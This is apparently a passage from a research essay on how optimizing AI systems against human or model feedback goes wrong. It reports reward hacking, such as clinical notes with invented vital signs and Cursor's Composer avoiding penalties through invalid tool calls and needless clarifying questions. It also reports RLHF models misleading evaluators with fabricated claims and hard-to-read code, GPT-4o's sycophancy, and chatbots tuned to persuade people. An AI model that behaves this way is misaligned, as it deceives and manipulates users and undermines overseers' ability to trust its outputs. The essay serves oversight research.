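The starting model gives the wrong answer so rarely that most labels confirm what the judge already gets right. Envelope sampling draws the wrong answer half the time, so about eight passes through the 58 questions are enough to find the wrong answer to every one. Matching 450 of these labels would therefore take more than 14,000 labels on the starting model's own answers. In a simplified model of the problem, Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that labelling the starting model's outputs takes about 1/ε times as many labels as envelope sampling, where ε is the share of those outputs that are bad. A share of 3.1% gives a factor of 32, close to the one they measured. They also prove that no method can do much better than envelope sampling.

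In the second experiment, which was closer to real use, a model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of medical appointments, and a judge scored how complete they were. The judge gave credit for vital signs, so the model learned to invent them. After eight labels on the starting model's notes and 128 training updates, 19.8% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs, up from 1.6% before training. When envelope sampling chose the eight labels, 1.0% did. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, supplied the labels in place of a physician.

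Much of this benefit is available without the envelope. Dandapanthula and colleagues also labelled notes straight from the policy optimized against the judge. After 64 training updates, 1 of 192 notes had three or more invented vital signs, compared with 4 under envelope sampling and 29 with labels on the starting model's notes. The envelope had a clear advantage in a simulation where the judge overrated four bad outputs by very different amounts. There, the optimized policy produced almost nothing but the most overrated output, so labelling its outputs corrected that error and left the other three.

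## What was spent and found when real people gave the feedback

Most of the experiments above used a model in place of human raters, so they can't show how optimization affects a person's judgment. A few researchers have measured this on real people. Several companies also train or choose models based on their customers' reactions, with far more people but much weaker measurement.

### Steering people through a model of their choices

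*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) describes something very close to a surrogate attack on people. In its first task, a player repeatedly picks one of two squares and sees either a smiley face, worth a cent, or a sad one. Before each pick, a program called the adversary decides whether each square would pay. The adversary is designed to get the player to favour a square that the researchers chose beforehand, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it can't simply reward one square more often.

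The only human data came from 484 people who had played an ordinary version of the game in an earlier study, or 48,400 choices if each person made 100. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a small neural network to predict a player's next choice from the earlier ones, then trained the adversary against the network. They tried 18 training settings, saved nine versions under each, played all 162 adversaries against the network 2,000 times and kept the best. That comparison alone took about 32 million simulated choices, or about 670 for every human one.

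Then 157 new people played against the winning adversary. They picked the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from equal rewards. The same adversary had reached 76.4% against the network, so most of the effect transferred to people. It did this mainly by assigning the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to pick that square, which used up those rewards without the player seeing them.

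An adversary trained on artificial players that followed a textbook learning rule scored only 58.1% against the network fitted to people, so the human data mattered.

In two further tasks the method worked with very different amounts of data:

- In a key-pressing task, 770 people responded to 350 signals each, about 270,000 responses. The adversary could change only the position of the rare signals that meant "don't press". New players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.
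- In an investment game, 232 people made ten decisions each, or 2,320 in all. The adversary played the partner who receives the investment and decides how much to pay back. It repaid generously at first, then less and less, and earned significantly more than a partner who repaid at random. (A second adversary, trained to even out the two players' earnings, narrowed the gap between them.)

These measurements are clean, and the budgets are small by RLHF standards. But the stakes were a few cents and the tasks allow only a handful of responses, so the results are weak evidence of how many queries it would take to change someone's beliefs. In the square and investment games, the adversary saw each player's choices as they made them. A chatbot can do the same within a conversation, but a policy that writes one summary can't.

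Some attacks may need no data about people's choices. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that image changes designed to fool neural networks also swayed people, including those who compared two altered images with no time limit. Such an attack uses no human queries, though the networks learned from images that people had labelled.

### Choosing each reply by its predicted effect on opinion

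Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used RLHF methods to deliberately change people's minds. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers measured the effect as the difference from a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

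They fitted a reward model to 56,283 of these conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move, given the conversation so far. At about nine minutes each, the conversations took about 8,400 hours of people's time, compared with five hours or less for an Atari game. At every turn of a new conversation, the chatbot drafted 12 replies (20 in a later study) and sent the one with the highest reward-model score.

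By the best-of-n formula, selection applies at most 1.6 nats per turn with 12 drafts and 2.0 with 20. Conversations averaged seven turns, so an average conversation involved 84 scored replies and at most 11 nats with 12 drafts per turn, or 140 scored replies and at most 14 nats with 20.

The selection raised the persuasive effect of two of Meta's open Llama models by 2.32 percentage points. The effect of the smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. For models that companies had already trained heavily, the average gain was only 0.63 points, and in one of the two studies there was no gain. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that such models write more uniform replies, so the reward model has less to choose from. If so, the true distance was also well below the formula's limit.

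The selected replies were somewhat less accurate. Among the open models, the share of claims rated accurate fell by 2.22 points, while the number of checkable claims per conversation rose by 1.15. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When told to use made-up information, one model made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, people respond to a large number of claims, and a model that makes more claims gets more of them wrong.

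Much less selection worked about as well. The researchers also gave the chatbots one of eight persuasion strategies at random, along with a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The best strategy, loading the conversation with facts and evidence, beat the basic instruction by 2.29 points. Picking one strategy out of eight takes at most 3 bits. As in the earlier bulleted-list case, the choice then applies to every conversation, but here the effect was measured on real people.

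*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used that winning strategy in follow-up experiments. It compared prompted chatbots with people, including 56 elite competitive debaters, and no reward model chose the replies. The chatbots moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters. In a separate test, they were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

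The study also gave 43 returning human debaters the kind of feedback an attacker gets. The researchers marked up their old transcripts with how far every listener's opinion had moved, and showed the debaters what the chatbot would have written instead. After two four-hour sessions, the debaters had improved by 1.0 point, which is within the range of chance. The chatbots lost their lead only when the researchers made them write short messages at human speed.

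Of these studies, the 2025 one best isolates the effect of selection. The same model talked to randomly assigned people with and without the reward model, so the reward model explains the difference. The study measured changes of opinion immediately after a paid conversation. A month after talking with GPT-4o without reward-model selection, people kept between 36% and 42% of the change. Whether a change of opinion on a policy question counts as harm is a separate question, and the fall in accuracy is better evidence of harm than the persuasion.

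### Wrong answers that people approve

Wen and colleagues looked for unintended harm. They trained models with ordinary PPO, then asked people to judge the outputs on two tasks where the right answer was known. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

They trained one reward model for the story questions on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They trained the other on 8,525 human judgments of arguments about the same kind of question. No reward model was available for programming, so they watched their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They therefore based the reward on whether a program passed the two easiest tests. This crude rule predicted an evaluator's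 verdict nearly as well as another evaluator did, with a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students. For each setup, they judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions, without knowing which model wrote which output.

| Task and reward | Human answers behind the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
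|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, Arena votes | 38,716 comparisons | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Story questions, task judgments | 8,525 judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | None, apart from the pilot | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly any more correct after RLHF. In the second row, evaluators ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin. (The last column rests on roughly 100 questions per setup, those that both versions of the model got wrong, so the figures are less precise than they look.)

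After RLHF, the question-answering model made up statistics and quotations that evaluators found convincing, while the original model's fabrications were often nonsense. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. In one example, the original model's program failed the evaluators' first test, although it passed 58.3% of the full test suite. The evaluators accepted the program written after RLHF, which passed 26.8%.

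The programming row is the most surprising for a count of queries, because the share of wrong programs that evaluators approved rose by 18 points even though the training used no human verdicts. The trainer instead needed a fair idea of how people check code.

The story result is in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the policy. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models received none of the story. Since neither the policy nor the reward models could tell which answers were correct, the policy could raise its score only by sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the policy learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time and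 argue for it.

They then repeated the Arena version with a newer model and gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased.

In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but removed the stories again. Accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Changing the model and the prompting was enough to remove the effect, which weakens their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for it. The original result seems to have been fragile in several ways.

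Wen and colleagues replied in a section of the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that popular training software commonly cuts text short, and that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose because real raters don't have time to check a long article either. The second point is partly fair, since their own evaluators had the whole story but only three minutes to read about 5,000 tokens, which would require reading several times faster than most people do. But a rater who skims an article still has more information than a reward model with no article, and their paper doesn't mention that the policy's copy was missing most of its text.

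Evaluators did approve more wrong answers, and that measurement still stands. It shows that training against a reward that can't detect errors produces errors that people can't detect either, and that this takes few queries or none. It doesn't show that ordinary RLHF does the same when the reward model's input includes the evidence. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the policy that reached 72% would also fool evaluators more often. The criticism applies less to the programming result, because the code cut short only about 30% of the problem descriptions, though a cap on output length may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

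Wen and colleagues ran a control experiment that supports this reading. When they rewarded the model for being correct, its outputs became more correct, and raters' approval of wrong outputs rose much less.

### Users as raters

Chandna and colleagues' criticism concerns feedback from hired annotators, not from users. They accept that training on user feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in real products.

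The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The update had reached all users by April 25, 2025. The new model flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the old version the next day.

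Besides using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the update changed how the model used memories of past chats and added fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked good alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

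OpenAI did not say how many thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings went into the reward, or how much weight they had, so the query budget is unknown. It also did not measure the harm, and its pre-release checks did not test for sycophancy.

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings shaped the reward, and a small group of users then seemed to like the finished model in an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others the old. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the users' signals were positive. An A/B test of this kind measures the same approval that training had already optimized for, so it can catch a model that users dislike but will pass one that has learned to please them.

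The code editor Cursor has published far more about its numbers. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simple version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

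0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the policy does best by staying quiet whenever p is below 25%.

There is no reward model here. The user's keypress is the score, so each scored sample is also a query to a person, and the two layers of RLHF collapse into one. Cursor can afford this because Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, about as many every five minutes as Llama 2-Chat had comparisons in total. It releases a new version to users and collects the data for the next training step in 1.5 to 2 hours, during which 25 to 33 million requests come in. (Many of these requests show no suggestion, and Cursor doesn't say how many of the rest it trains on.)

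The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before. The training mainly reduced unwanted suggestions, which helps anyone who finds them distracting.

In 2026 Cursor extended the method to Composer, its coding agent, which carries out whole tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, converts them into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it. In an A/B test, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

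The cycle also produced two exploits. The training data originally left out any task in which the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it never wrote. Without a fix, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor's engineers noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

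Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with on live users, who are trying to get work done and will complain. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. Their argument depends on that condition. Both of the exploits they report took advantage of how the reward was calculated, and both left a visible trace. By contrast, code that exploited users' own judgment, by reading well and passing a quick check but failing a month later, would stay in the codebase longer and draw fewer complaints within the hour or so that Composer's feedback takes to arrive, so both of Cursor's metrics would improve.

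Other companies' reports are similar, with large numbers of users and business metrics as the outcome.

- *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) trained reward models on signs of engagement in users' conversations and had them choose among a chatbot's candidate replies. User retention rose by more than 30%.
- *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests searches on the homepage of Taobao, the Chinese shopping site. Over a thirty-day test, orders credited to it rose by 10.31%. That figure is for the whole system. A separate ten-day test found that daily reinforcement learning on users' clicks raised the click rate.

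A chatbot can retain users because it is good company or because it is hard to stop using, and we can't tell which from the engagement study's metrics.

### Best-of-n over whole models

A developer can also use people's judgments to choose between finished models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many private versions of a model on its voters and publish only the score they preferred. Leading up to the Llama 4 release, Meta had 27 private models on the main leaderboard, and 43 including the image leaderboard.

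Arena scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that reward models use, so each score is an estimate with some error. Choosing the highest of several estimates therefore rewards luck as well as quality. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models from other developers between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

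The identical copies had error margins of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. On the Arena's scale, where 400 points means odds of ten to one, that precision takes around 1,000 votes. If 27 private models each got that many, the search would have used about 27,000 votes. The top scorer among 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high, on average, from luck alone. A model with a 22-point lead would win about 53% of votes against the other model.

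Real variants differ, so the actual gain could be larger. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but they state the result in two ways that don't agree: about 100 points from 10 variants in one place, and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. They also couldn't see the scores of Meta's private models, so they can't say how much Meta gained, if anything. (Most of the authors work at Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard. The paper says so, and that the Cohere models were part of the experiment.)

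Choosing among 27 models is much weaker selection than choosing among 27 replies. Best-of-27 on replies can move a policy up to 2.3 nats on every prompt, while choosing one fixed model out of 27 can move the outputs at most ln 27, or 3.3 nats, in total over all prompts, compared with picking a model at random. The danger is that a developer who uses the results to decide what to try next is optimizing for the voters' choices, with each round of variants starting from the last winner.

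Training on the voters' data is a stronger use of it. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks.

The same practice is routine inside products. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for the Copilot feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. Engineers try them internally, then GitHub uses the most promising ones for a small share of real requests and tracks how often users accept or hide the suggestions. Picking the best of several dozen candidates by acceptance is best-of-n with users as the scorer, even though it isn't an attack and much of it is quality control.

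### Who checks the result

| Case | Answers from people | Selection | Measured effect | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dezfouli and colleagues, square game | About 48,400 choices | Best of 162 adversaries | Target chosen 70% of the time | Compared with an even split |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, open models | 56,283 conversations | Best of 12 replies per turn | Opinions moved 2.32 points further | Random assignment, fact-checking |
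| Wen and colleagues, programming | None in training | PPO on two easy tests | Approval of wrong programs up 18.3 points | Full test suites |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o update | Unpublished | Reinforcement learning, then an A/B test | No figure; withdrawn | Complaints after release |
| Singh and colleagues, Meta's private models | About 27,000 votes (estimate) | Best of 27 models | About 22 points from luck alone (estimate) | None beyond the votes |
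| Jackson and colleagues, Tab | Part of 400 million requests a day | Reinforcement learning, new model every 1.5 to 2 hours | Acceptance rate up 28% | The same accept decisions |

The measured effects in the table don't grow with the number of answers. The largest harm came from a training run that used no human judgments, and the run with the most answers produced a tidier autocomplete. The rows measure different things, so this doesn't show that more queries do less damage. Each of the three experiments had something to compare people's answers with, such as a known solution or a control group, while product developers mostly check their models with the same reactions they train them on.

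In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, approval rose by 14.3 points. A company tracking only approval would have seen that as a large improvement. The researchers could tell that the extra approval was mistaken only because they had a full set of tests for every program.

A company could run the same check without asking its users anything more. Cursor already records which of Composer's edits stay in the code. For a sample of projects with thorough tests, it could run those tests on the edits users kept from the old checkpoint and from the new one, and compare the share that fail. If that share rose along with the acceptance rate, the training would have been teaching the model to get users to accept bad code.
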